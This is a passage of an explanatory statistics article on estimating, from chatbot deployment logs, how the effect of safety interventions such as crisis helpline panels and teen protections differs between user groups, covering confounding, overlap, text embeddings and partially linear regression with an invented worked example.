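# Estimating from deployment logs how a safety intervention's effect differs between user populations: partially linear regression and structural mean models

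## Safety interventions, deployment logs and the problem of comparing users

A safety intervention is a measure that an AI chatbot company applies to a conversation or an account to reduce harm to users. For example, a chatbot may show helpline numbers to a user who writes about suicide, or refuse to give instructions for self-harm. An account that seems to belong to a teenager may get a version of the product with less violent and sexual content. Whether an intervention reduces harm is a causal question, and so is whether it helps some users more than others, such as teenagers more than adults, or people who write in English more than people who write in Portuguese.

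An experiment would answer both questions most directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group ended up slightly less lonely, and because assignment was random, the groups had no other systematic reason to differ. Companies seldom assign crisis panels at random. A company that believes helpline numbers work will be reluctant to withhold them from a random half of the users who seem suicidal, so it shows them to whoever seems to need them. The company then has a deployment log, the stored record of conversations, account data and interventions from a system in real use. The log covers users who got the panel and users who did not, and those groups already differed before any panel appeared.

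### What a log contains

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, gives a fair idea of what deployment logs contain. The study used a table with one entry per user per day, which included the number of messages, the time of the user's first interaction with ChatGPT, the country of registration, the subscription plan, and the user's stated age in bands of five to seven years. It also used automated classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to label about 1.1 million sampled messages by topic and purpose without any person reading them. A study of a crisis panel would also need records of when the panel appeared and what the user did next.

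The same paper shows how much of a log can be excluded before analysis. Chatterji's team left out of the message samples users who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. These choices are sensible for a study of general usage, but the age exclusion would remove one of the two populations from a comparison of teenagers with adults. A user may also delete a conversation or lose an account because of the exchange that a safety study is about.

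Researchers outside the AI companies see much less of this data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for outside research groups on samples of about 250,000 conversations each, drawn from its Free, Pro and Max plans but not from business customers. For *WildChat* (2024), the best-known public log, Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish the chats. They released about a million conversations with timestamps, country, state, browser details and a scrambled version of each internet address. Users needed no account, so the data include no account history, and researchers have to identify people by their scrambled addresses. These are a poor substitute for accounts when a researcher needs to know, for example, whether the same user came back in distress a week later. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which tracks users over time in a later and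 larger release of WildChat, discards 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, mostly to remove shared networks, and still treats its user-level results with caution.

### How interventions reach users

On Claude.ai, for example, Anthropic runs a classifier over active conversations. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a crisis banner appears with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. Fiction centred on suicide can trigger the banner, and under Anthropic's published protocol the system also looks for users who want advice on helping somebody else. So some people who see the banner are in acute danger, while others are writing fiction or are worried about a friend. As a group, they are still more likely to be at risk than the people who never see it.

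According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner does not reappear for about two hours after a user has seen it. If the user writes something alarming an hour later, the earlier banner is the reason no new one appears, so an analyst would be wrong to count that hour as "no intervention". The helplines shown depend on the user's location, and the safety plan, a short personal guide for getting through a crisis, is available in nine languages. Claude.ai's logs are well suited to comparing languages or countries, but they are nearly useless for comparing teenagers with adults, because the service is open only to adults and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

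ChatGPT's teen protections apply to whole accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's age, the hours when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation as a signal. OpenAI applies the protections when the estimate is uncertain, too. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically put accounts into a separate teen experience if the model estimates that the user is under 18 or the user's stated age is 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes this experience as having extra safeguards around self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content.

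Topics and hours of use can be related to a person's risk, whatever their age. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot about loneliness at three in the morning may be at higher risk than someone who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon. The predictions also change, so an account can be without protections one month and under them the next. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager can submit a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company. If Persona confirms the person's age, OpenAI lifts the protections and stops running age prediction on that account. The adults who do this are presumably the ones whom the protections get in the way of, so those who stay under the protections are probably not representative of all the adults the system mistook for teenagers.

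The label "teen" can be based on a user's stated age, verified age or predicted age. If an analyst groups users by predicted age, the variables for population and intervention become almost identical in the data.

Official descriptions of a rule may not match what users receive. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Test accounts registered as adults never moved into the teen experience over many days, even after the tester claimed to be 13. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and none of these accounts triggered the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The test accounts are not a sample of real teenagers, but the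 results show why an analysis should use the log's record of what each account received instead of reconstructing it from the policy.

Some safety measures use a user's history by design. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model has written short notes about earlier signs of serious risk since May 2026, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later chats. ChatGPT can therefore treat the same message with more caution from one user than from another. Other measures work only if users set them up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported on a ChatGPT feature that connects a person at risk of suicide with someone they trust, and warned that setting it up may be hard for someone in crisis. Users who manage it probably have a friend to name and the ability to plan ahead,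 and both would help them even without the feature.

A model update, by contrast, goes to everyone. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with a version trained, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress and direct people to human support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses that did not fully comply with the company's standards fell by about 65% both in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms and in those about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot. The estimates come from production traffic, the conversations of real users, before and after the change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) identifies the two model versions as those of August 15 and October 3.

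A comparison of two periods picks up whatever else changed between them, and OpenAI was also expanding access to hotlines and rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. The bigger limitation is how the outcome was measured. A response is compliant if it fits OpenAI's written description of good behaviour, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on this judgment 71% to 77% of the time. The 65% to 80% figure therefore measures what the model wrote. Those responses could well have helped users, but we can't tell from the figure whether fewer users hurt themselves or more of them called a helpline.

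The rarity of the relevant conversations makes all of this harder. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users that Chatterji and colleagues reported for July 2025. Signs of suicidal thinking appeared in 0.05% of messages. If a classifier caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, about one flag in 23 would be correct. Such flags often determine who gets an intervention and also serve as the outcome, so their errors can enter an analysis twice.

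### Why the effect may differ between populations

An effect modifier is a characteristic, such as age group or language, across which the size of an effect differs. Both of these may well modify the effect of a safety intervention. OpenAI justifies its teen protections by known differences between teenagers and adults in impulse control, risk perception and sensitivity to peers, and a panel that works by making a person pause could work differently on someone more impulsive. Language matters more directly, because someone who reads only Tamil can make little use of a safety plan in German.

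An intervention may affect new and long-standing accounts differently because people learn. The best evidence comes from education. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) uses logs from a learning platform where students could ask for a human tutor. The estimated benefit was larger for students who had used the tutoring more often before, and the estimates for single sessions ranged from a gain of about 20 percentage points to a loss of about 20. A crisis banner could instead become less effective with repeated exposure as users learn to dismiss it, so we should not assume the direction in advance.

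Technology companies routinely look for such differences. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) describes assessing how effects vary across user segments, such as those defined by country or baseline engagement, as a common task. However, a difference in association is easily mistaken for a difference in effect. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. It also linked deliberate use to age. These findings are useful for describing who is doing well, but because nobody assigned the users their habits, they don't establish how changing those habits would affect wellbeing at any age.

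### Potential outcomes and confounders

For one account at a moment when a panel could appear, let A be 1 if the panel appears and 0 if it does not. Let Y be the outcome, for instance 1 if the user sends another risk-flagged message within seven days and 0 otherwise. The account has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the panel and Y(0) without it. The panel's effect on that account is Y(1) − Y(0), but the log can contain only one of these two outcomes.

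Simulation avoids this problem. Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, generated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and artificial users in crisis, repeating the same user profiles across models. It called such a controlled comparison impossible in real deployments, "where no two users have the same conversation twice". With real people, the analyst has to rely on averages over groups.

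Let S be the user population and X all the recorded covariates, that is, the characteristics in the log from before the intervention, including S. The average effect among accounts with characteristics X is

τ(X) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X],

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among accounts with". The population S is an effect modifier if the average effect differs from one value of S to another.

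A confounder is a variable that affects both who receives the intervention and the outcome. Severity of distress is the obvious one, since it makes both the panel and a later alarming message more likely. A variable can be both a confounder and an effect modifier, as severity probably is. When the log does not record a confounder, or the analysis leaves it out, the result is subject to unmeasured confounding.

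Analysts get from the log to τ(X) by assuming that assignment is as good as random given X. In symbols, (Y(1), Y(0)) is independent of A given X. In words: among accounts that look alike in every recorded respect, those that got the panel would have fared the same, on average, as those that did not, had neither group got it, and likewise had both got it. The rest takes two steps. Accounts with the panel reveal their Y(1), and under the assumption their average is the average Y(1) of *all* accounts with the same X. The same goes for accounts without the panel and Y(0). Subtracting gives

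τ(X) = E[Y | A = 1, X] − E[Y | A = 0, X],

and everything on the right-hand side is in the log.

How believable the assumption is depends on how the treatment is assigned. When a classifier triggers a panel, its decision can depend only on its inputs. If X contains all of those inputs, a user's troubles outside the chat can affect whether the panel appears only through X, however strongly they affect the outcome. But if the classifier follows a fixed rule, accounts with identical inputs all get the same treatment, so there are no treated and untreated accounts with the same inputs to compare. If the log keeps only a coarse label such as "mental health", the severity that triggered the panel is missing from X and the assumption fails. When users make the choice themselves, as when they add a trusted contact or an adult verifies their age, many of the reasons that matter are never logged.

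Nearly every method for this problem uses two functions of X. The propensity score, e(X), is the probability of receiving the intervention given the recorded covariates. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced it in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects* (1983) and proved that if assignment is as good as random given X, it is also as good as random given the single number e(X). The other function, m(X), is the mean outcome among all accounts with characteristics X, with or without the intervention. Statisticians call both nuisance functions because an analyst needs them to estimate the effect but has no interest in them for their own sake.

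### An invented example

The following data are invented. A chatbot has 20,000 adult accounts and 20,000 teen accounts. In each population, half the accounts are low-risk and half are high-risk, based on messages sent before any panel could appear. Without the panel, 10% of low-risk accounts and 40% of high-risk accounts send a further risk-flagged message within seven days. The panel lowers these rates to 8% and 30%, respectively, in both populations. The company is more cautious with teens, so it shows the panel to 50% of low-risk and 90% of high-risk teens, compared with 10% of low-risk and 50% of high-risk adults. Within each of the four groups, who sees the panel is random.

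| Invented group | Accounts with panel | Further flagged message, with panel | Accounts without panel | Further flagged message, without panel | e(X) | m(X) | τ(X), in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, low-risk | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 0.10 | 0.098 | −2 |
| Adults, high-risk | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 0.50 | 0.350 | −10 |
| Teens, low-risk | 5,000 | 400 (8%) | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 0.50 | 0.090 | −2 |
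| Teens, high-risk | 9,000 | 2,700 (30%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 0.90 | 0.310 | −10 |

If we ignore risk and compare accounts with and without the panel, the panel seems to do harm in both groups. Among adults, 1,580 of the 6,000 accounts with the panel (26.3%) send a further flagged message, against 2,900 of the 14,000 without it (20.7%), a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Among teens, the figures are 3,100 of 14,000 (22.1%) against 900 of 6,000 (15.0%), a difference of 7.1 points. A product team with only these four percentages would conclude that the panel backfires, and more so for teens, and might well switch it off for them first.

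Both conclusions are false. The effect is −2 points for half of each population and −10 points for the other half, so the true average effect is −6.0 points among both adults and teens.

Because the data are invented, both potential outcomes are known and the error can be traced. Five in six of the adults who received the panel are high-risk. Without the panel, 35.0% of all adult recipients would have sent another flagged message, compared with 20.7% of the adults who did not receive it. This baseline gap of 14.3 points is larger than the panel's benefit. The gap is the same for teens, whose corresponding rates are 29.3% and 15.0%. The extra 1.5 points of apparent harm to teens arise because the average benefit among recipients is smaller for teens than for adults. The panel works identically on each kind of account in both populations, but high-risk accounts benefit most, and only 64% of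 the teen recipients are high-risk, compared with 83% of the adult recipients. The weight a method gives to each kind of account can therefore be enough to create a difference between populations.

Comparing accounts within the same row of the table solves the problem here, because in each row the rate with the panel minus the rate without it is the true effect. High-risk adults and low-risk teens both have a propensity score of 0.50. An analyst who pooled all accounts with that score would find a rate of 19% with the panel and 25% without it. The difference of −6 points is a correct average for the pool, but it is not the effect for either group. A comparison of populations therefore has to hold S fixed as well as the propensity score.

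If the log had no column for risk, the analyst would have only the raw comparison and could not detect the mistake from the remaining data. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The apparent harm to adults is already more than eight standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the usual measure of sampling noise.

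## Defining the effect and checking whether the logs can show it

In the invented example, all accounts start their seven days at the same point and there is one fixed panel. With a real log, an analyst has to decide when the seven days start and what counts as the panel, and a bad choice can make a helpful panel look harmful before anyone fits a model. It helps to write down the experiment the company would have run if it could, then look for each part of it in the log. Epidemiologists call this experiment a target trial. *Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a target trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) gives consensus guidance on reporting studies that imitate one.

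### The unit, the start, the outcome and the version

The experiment could randomise messages, conversations or accounts. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) worked with messages. They paired each exploratory question from a chatbot with a more routine question from the same model family and broad topic, matched the pairs on what the user had done earlier in the conversation, and compared the users' next messages. They describe the results as associations because unrecorded differences may remain. Randomising messages suits outcomes that arrive within a minute but is a poor fit for a seven-day outcome. One person may send thirty messages in an evening, all followed by the same week, and a panel after the third can change the other twenty-seven.

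Averages over conversations mostly describe heavy users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that people who were active on more days also held more conversations per day and used the chatbot for more complex tasks. They averaged within each user first, so that each user counted equally. For a crisis panel, the simplest choice is usually one row per account, starting when the account first qualifies during the study period.

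Follow-up has to start at the same moment for treated and untreated accounts. In an HIV trial used as an example in *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), it starts for every patient when they are assigned to a strategy. A log has no such date for people who saw no panel, so the analyst has to create one. A workable choice is the account's first message above a low risk score, well below the level at which panels usually appear. The seven days start at that message for every account, and A is 1 if a panel appears in reply to it and 0 if not.

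Suppose an analyst instead counts an account as treated if it saw a panel at any time that week. Among the 10,000 invented high-risk adults, 5,000 saw the panel at the start, and 1,500 of them (30%) sent a further flagged message. Of the 5,000 who did not see it at the start, 2,000 (40%) sent one. If half of those 2,000 messages triggered a panel, the analyst moves 1,000 accounts with bad outcomes into the treated group. The treated group now has 2,500 bad outcomes in 6,000 accounts (41.7%) and the untreated group has 1,000 in 4,000 (25.0%), so the panel appears to raise the rate by almost 17 points when it actually lowers it by 10.

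Immortal time bias is a related error that usually makes the intervention look more effective than it is. It arises when the analyst counts as treated a period that people had to get through safely before they could be treated. For example, someone who adds a trusted contact on the 20th must still have been using the service that day. If follow-up starts on the 1st and the analyst counts this person as treated from then, the analysis wrongly credits the trusted contact with the nineteen days before it was added.

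Some accounts without a panel at the start will see one on day three. The comparison is therefore between showing a panel now and not showing one now, with the company's usual practice afterwards in both cases. This comparison is sensible, but it doesn't show what would happen if an account never saw a panel.

The outcome definition needs a rule for accounts that never return. If Y is 1 when an account sends another flagged message and 0 otherwise, these accounts get a 0, as do accounts whose owners feel better. But someone annoyed by the panel may have taken the conversation to another chatbot. If the panel drives away teens more readily than adults, it will seem to work better on teens. An analyst should therefore also compare how many accounts returned.

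A = 1 also has to refer to a single intervention. Hernán and Robins imagine a man who has a fatal heart attack after gaining 20 kilograms by exercising less, but who would have escaped it had he gained the same weight by eating more. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" then has no single value. They don't require every detail to be specified, such as which direction a runner goes round a park. But a panel with a local number that someone answers at night is probably a different intervention from a panel with a link to an international directory. If English speakers get the first and Portuguese speakers the second, the difference in effect between the two groups partly reflects the difference between the panels. A = 0 needs the same care. Since its October 2025 update, ChatGPT's own replies may already direct a distressed user to human support, so a reply without the panel can still contain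 much of the panel's content.

### Whose average effect?

To choose a policy, a company usually needs an average of the effects τ(X), and the average depends on which accounts it covers. For population s, the average effect in the whole population is

E[τ(X) | S = s],

and the average effect among those treated is

E[τ(X) | A = 1, S = s].

The average effect among the treated is the benefit the company would lose if it switched the panel off for the people who get it now. The average effect among the untreated is what it would gain by showing the panel to everyone else.

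| Average effect in the invented example, in points | Adults | Teens |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Accounts that got the panel | −8.7 | −7.1 |
| Accounts that did not | −4.9 | −3.3 |

The adults who got the panel were 1,000 low-risk accounts with an effect of −2 and 5,000 high-risk accounts with an effect of −10, which average to −8.7. The teens who got it were 5,000 low-risk and 9,000 high-risk accounts with the same two effects, which average to −7.1. The average effect is larger for adults than for teens, both among accounts that got the panel and among those that did not, yet the two populations have the same average effect overall. This happens because the company showed the panel to 70% of teens and only 30% of adults, so the overall teen average gives more weight to recipients, who have larger effects on average. The 1.5-point gap among recipients is correct, but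 it reflects only which accounts the company chose to show the panel.

The effect among the treated is easier to estimate. Hernán and Robins point out that it requires untreated accounts to be a valid guide to what would have happened to treated accounts without the intervention, but requires no assumption about how untreated accounts would have reacted to it. It also requires less overlap, since the propensity score only has to stay below 1, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) note in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. Accounts that could never have got the panel are not a problem because this average doesn't include them.

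### Differences by age, and differences on which scale

An effect can differ by age group without age causing the difference. Hernán and Robins describe a heart transplant whose effect on mortality differs between Greeks and Romans. If the effect differs because surgery is better in Greece, then nationality is a surrogate effect modifier and the quality of surgery is the causal one. Improving surgery in Rome to match Greece would then remove the difference.

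A panel might help teens more than adults only because teens more often use the phone app, where the panel fills the screen. A company deciding where to show the current panel can use that difference. But a company redesigning the desktop version would be wrong to attribute the difference to age, because a larger desktop panel might remove it. Adjusting for the reasons some accounts got the panel isn't enough to show that age itself is responsible. The analyst would also have to account for every other difference between teens and adults that could change the panel's effect.

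Whether an effect differs between groups can depend on how we measure it. Hernán and Robins give a case in which treatment raises one group's risk from 80% to 90% and another's from 10% to 20%. The difference is 10 points in both groups, but the risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, is about 1.1 in the first and 2 in the second. In the invented example, the effect is five times as large for high-risk accounts (−10 points) as for low-risk accounts (−2 points), but the risk ratios are close, at 0.75 and 0.80. The group with the larger effect on one measure can also have the smaller effect on the other.

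If two groups have the same risk ratio r but different baseline risks p, their risk differences, p(r − 1), also differ unless r is 1. So when baseline risks differ and the intervention has an effect, that effect must vary between the groups on the ratio scale, the difference scale, or both. The claim that "the panel works better for teens" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

Differences are usually the better choice for a safety team because they express the effect as a number of people. Preventing one further flagged message takes 50 panels among low-risk accounts and 10 among high-risk accounts. Ratios of 0.80 and 0.75 would hide this gap, although ratios may carry over better to a population with a different baseline risk. The analyst should pick the scale before seeing the results, since it's easy to find one that makes a disappointing difference between groups look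 larger.

### Choosing the covariates

X has to include the confounders. When software decides who gets the panel, the analyst can find many of them by reconstructing the inputs the software used: the message, the earlier turns that the classifier read, the score, the threshold in force, the country setting, the time since the last panel, and any stored notes about earlier signs of risk. The engineers who run the trigger will usually know these inputs better than a statistician. X also has to contain the values used at the time, because a score recomputed with a newer classifier may differ from the one that triggered the panel.

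X should also include calendar time, model version and account age. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much over six months as individual users did. Most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. If a company also showed more panels in the later months, a comparison that ignores the date will mix the panel's effect with the change in who was using the chatbot.

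The covariates must exclude anything the panel may have changed. That rules out later messages and, less obviously, a topic label or length that the system computed for the whole conversation after it ended. If the panel helps by getting people to close the chat and call somebody, conversations with a panel will be shorter, and comparing only conversations of equal length will remove part of the benefit from the estimate. *Causal inference methods for evaluating comparative effectiveness* lists both this mistake and immortal time bias among the errors that writing out a target trial helps to prevent.

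Some variables affect who gets the intervention and nothing else. In Hernán and Robins's example, surgeons give a heart to a patient whose tissue type matches it. If tissue type doesn't otherwise affect survival, the analysis can ignore it. A server fault that hid the panel from a random 2% of accounts would be similar. Including the fault in X would gain nothing and would discard some of the best evidence in the log, the accounts that missed the panel only because of the fault.

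### Conversation text as a confounder

A crisis classifier's input is mostly text. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) distinguishes text that stands in for a confounder from text whose language is itself the confounder. Crisis conversations can involve both, because a person's wording is evidence of how much danger they are in and also affects the classifier's output, even when it is poor evidence of danger.

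Analysts can't match accounts on their exact words, so they convert each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that are similar for similar texts. An ordinary embedding keeps the general subject and tone but may lose a detail that hardly changes the subject, such as whether the writer has set a date. It may also represent one language more precisely than another, which leaves more confounding in one population than in the other and makes the effects seem to differ.

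Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) showed in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* that, if adjusting for the full text is enough, an embedding can replace the text as long as it keeps either whatever predicts the outcome with and without the intervention or whatever predicts the intervention. Information that predicts only the outcome or only the intervention can be discarded. They trained a language model to predict the intervention, the outcome and missing words together, so that the embedding would keep the information needed for adjustment. In tests with real documents and simulated outcomes, this gave better estimates than related embeddings without that training.

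Adjusting for confounding with off-the-shelf text embeddings can give a less accurate estimate than not adjusting at all. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) took real newsgroup posts and European Union laws and simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on the topic. The true effect was always 2. They adjusted using standard embeddings and double machine learning, which predicts treatment and outcome separately and then combines the predictions. This increased the error in all four settings, in one of them from 0.15 to 0.19. They used simple prediction models and suspect that more careful tuning would help, so the result is a caution about default settings more than about embeddings in general.

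They got smaller errors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each embedding as a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. People can often interpret these features, for example as "mentions scripture", and so can check whether an expected confounder is missing. But when Zhong and colleagues compared only texts that matched on all the features, they kept fewer than 1 in 200 of the treated texts. With double machine learning they kept all the texts, but the confidence intervals did not contain the true effect in any simulation, however they represented the text.

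The small number of matches reflects a general conflict between controlling for confounders and preserving overlap. Overlap means that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving the intervention and some of not receiving it, or 0 < e(X) < 1. A richer X makes it more believable that no confounder is missing, but it also makes it easier to predict who got the panel. Once X predicts this perfectly, no treated and untreated accounts with the same X are left to compare. D'Amour and colleagues showed how quickly the problem grows with the number of covariates. If every account has at least a 5% chance of either treatment, no classifier can predict who got the panel with more than 95% accuracy, however many covariates it uses. Many small differences between treated and untreated accounts, spread over hundreds of text dimensions, can easily push accuracy above that limit.

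Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, studied an extreme case, the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly it gets a reply. The text determines whether the email is polite, so every propensity score given the full text is 0 or 1. They reduced each text to two numbers, its predicted outcomes with and without the treatment, and estimated the propensity score from those numbers alone. This discards information in the text that predicts the treatment but not the outcome.

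The same idea can help with a crisis panel. A short story about a suicide may trigger the classifier while revealing little about how its author will fare over the next week. The author's predicted outcome is then similar to that of many people who got no panel, which makes comparison possible again. However, if such stories *always* trigger the panel, the log contains none without it, so predicting their authors' outcomes without the panel requires extrapolation. And where the classifier works well, the words that trigger the panel also predict the outcome, so the comparison can ignore few of them.

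Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, instead mask the words that define the treatment before training the embedding. If the treatment is a positive review, they hide words such as "loved" and "hated". They also warn against erasing every trace of the treatment from an embedding, because confounders also predict treatment and would be erased with it. This warning applies to crisis panels, where masking "pills" and "tonight" would make the treated and untreated texts look more alike by hiding how much danger the writer was in.

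### Checking overlap

An analyst can partly check overlap, unlike the absence of unmeasured confounding. The basic check is a histogram of estimated propensity scores, drawn separately for treated and untreated accounts *within each population*. In the invented example, a pooled histogram has accounts with and without the panel at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so overlap looks good. Separate histograms show that every account at 0.1 is an adult and every account at 0.9 is a teen. Each account's score should come from a model fitted on other accounts, because a flexible model can fit its training data so closely that it pushes those accounts' scores towards 0 and 1.

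The accuracy of that model gives a second check. Even the best classifier will be wrong at least 10% of the time on accounts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. So if a classifier predicts panels with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of accounts can have scores in that range, which leaves few accounts that the team can compare. D'Amour and colleagues and Neubrander and colleagues both prove that the share of accounts with scores between α and 1 − α is at most the error rate divided by α.

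Effective sample size measures how much information is left after reweighting. To make the treated accounts represent the whole population, an analyst can give each a weight w of 1/e(X), and each untreated account a weight of 1/(1 − e(X)). The effective sample size of a group is then

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the actual number of accounts if all the weights are equal and falls as a few accounts come to dominate. Among the 6,000 invented teens without the panel, 5,000 low-risk accounts have a weight of 2 and 1,000 high-risk accounts have a weight of 10. The effective sample size is about 3,300. For the 14,000 teens with the panel it is about 12,900. What limits the comparison for teens is the 1,000 high-risk teens who got no panel. Because they are so few, the standard error of the effect for high-risk teens is 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for high-risk adults, although both groups have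 10,000 accounts.

Analysts often trim accounts, or drop them, when their scores are too close to 0 or 1. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that trimming changes the population and therefore the question. This can drastically change a comparison of populations. Suppose an analyst keeps only the invented accounts with scores between 0.15 and 0.85, which drops the low-risk adults at 0.1 and the high-risk teens at 0.9. The remaining adults are all high-risk, with an effect of −10, and the remaining teens are all low-risk, with an effect of −2. Trimming has therefore created an 8-point difference between two populations that had the same average effect.

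It is safer to trim by characteristics and apply the same limits to both populations, so that a risk level stays only if it has enough overlap among adults and among teens. With the limits above, this rule would drop everyone in the example. That would prompt the analyst to notice that the limits were too strict, since even the smallest group has 1,000 accounts, which is enough to work with. The write-up should describe who remains, for example "adults and teens with moderate risk scores".

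Some accounts should not be in the comparison at all. For example, an account has a propensity score of 0 during the two-hour gap after a Claude crisis banner. Hernán and Robins require overlap only for the kinds of people in the study population, so the analyst can make these accounts ineligible until the gap ends. This remedy is not available when predicted age determines both who counts as a teen and who gets the teen protections.

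### When the trigger is a fixed rule

Many triggers follow a rule such as "show the panel if the score exceeds c". Once the score is in X, e(X) is 1 for every account above c and 0 for every account at or below it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding then holds automatically, because A is constant among accounts with the same score, and a constant is independent of everything. But overlap fails completely, and no amount of data will restore it. A different analysis can still compare outcomes just above and just below c, but it gives the effect only near c.

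Using a coarse score can hide this lack of overlap in the histograms. Suppose that c is 0.65 and the log records the score only in steps of a tenth. The band from 0.6 to 0.7 then contains accounts with and without the panel, and its propensity score may be 0.4. The overlap diagnostics look excellent, but severity is a confounder again because every treated account in the band had a higher score than every untreated one.

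Good overlap therefore needs an explanation. If software decides who gets the panel and half of a group of seemingly identical accounts got it, something separated the two halves. If that was a random fault or a deliberate experiment, the halves are comparable. If the classifier read part of the conversation that the log did not keep, the halves may differ in ways that bias the estimate. Or the company may have moved the threshold in May, so that accounts with the same score got the panel in June but not in April. Adding the date to X then removes the overlap, and leaving it out means assuming that nothing else relevant changed between April and June.

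Where there is no overlap, a regression model still produces an estimate by extrapolating from accounts with overlap. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the effect is the same for everyone, overlap in part of the population is enough. But an analyst asking whether effects differ can't reasonably assume that they don't. Even the weaker assumption that the effect is constant within each population can be badly wrong. If the only invented accounts with overlap were those with scores of 0.5, an analyst making this assumption would estimate an effect of −10 for all adults and −2 for all teens.

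## Fitting a partially linear regression with effects that vary

In the invented example, an analyst can compare accounts with and without the panel inside each of four groups. A real log may hold hundreds of covariates, and then almost no two accounts are alike. Partially linear regression deals with this by giving the effect a simple formula and leaving everything else free. The basic model is

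Y = θA + g(X) + ε.

Here θ is the effect of the intervention, g(X) is the mean outcome without it among accounts with characteristics X, and ε is an error that averages zero for every combination of A and X. The function g can take any shape, so the analyst doesn't need to know in advance whether, for example, risk climbs steeply after midnight for teens but not at all for adults. As with any method that adjusts for recorded covariates, θ is a causal effect only if assignment is as good as random given X.

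### Regressing residuals on residuals

An ordinary regression needs a formula for g. Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, pointed out that a wrong formula generally leaves the estimate of θ wrong however large the sample is. His solution was to remove g from the equation. If we average both sides of the model over all accounts with the same X, the error averages zero and A averages e(X), so

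m(X) = θe(X) + g(X).

Subtracting this from the model gives

Y − m(X) = θ(A − e(X)) + ε,

and g has gone. The left side is the outcome residual, the gap between an account's outcome and the average for accounts like it. On the right is the intervention residual, V = A − e(X), which measures how surprising it was that the account did or didn't get the panel. The effect is the slope of a line through the origin that relates the two:

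θ = E[V(Y − m(X))] / E[V²].

Cases count most when the treatment someone received was unlikely given their characteristics. In the invented example, a high-risk teen has a 90% chance of getting the panel, so V is 0.1 for those who got it and −0.9 for those who didn't. The 1,000 high-risk teens without the panel are a tenth of their group but account for 90% of its total V².

The true m and e are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them. Flexible estimates of m and e improve slowly as the number of accounts, n, grows. Robinson proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the estimate of θ still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does in an ordinary regression.

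### Letting the effect vary

To compare populations, replace the constant θ with a formula. Let S be 1 for teens and 0 for adults, let R be 1 for high-risk accounts and 0 for low-risk ones, and suppose that

τ(X) = β0 + β1·S + β2·R.

The same subtraction now gives

Y − m(X) = β0·V + β1·(S·V) + β2·(R·V) + ε.

The analyst multiplies the intervention residual by each modifier and regresses the outcome residual on the three resulting columns, with no intercept. The lecture notes *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describe this regression for any list of modifiers chosen in advance.

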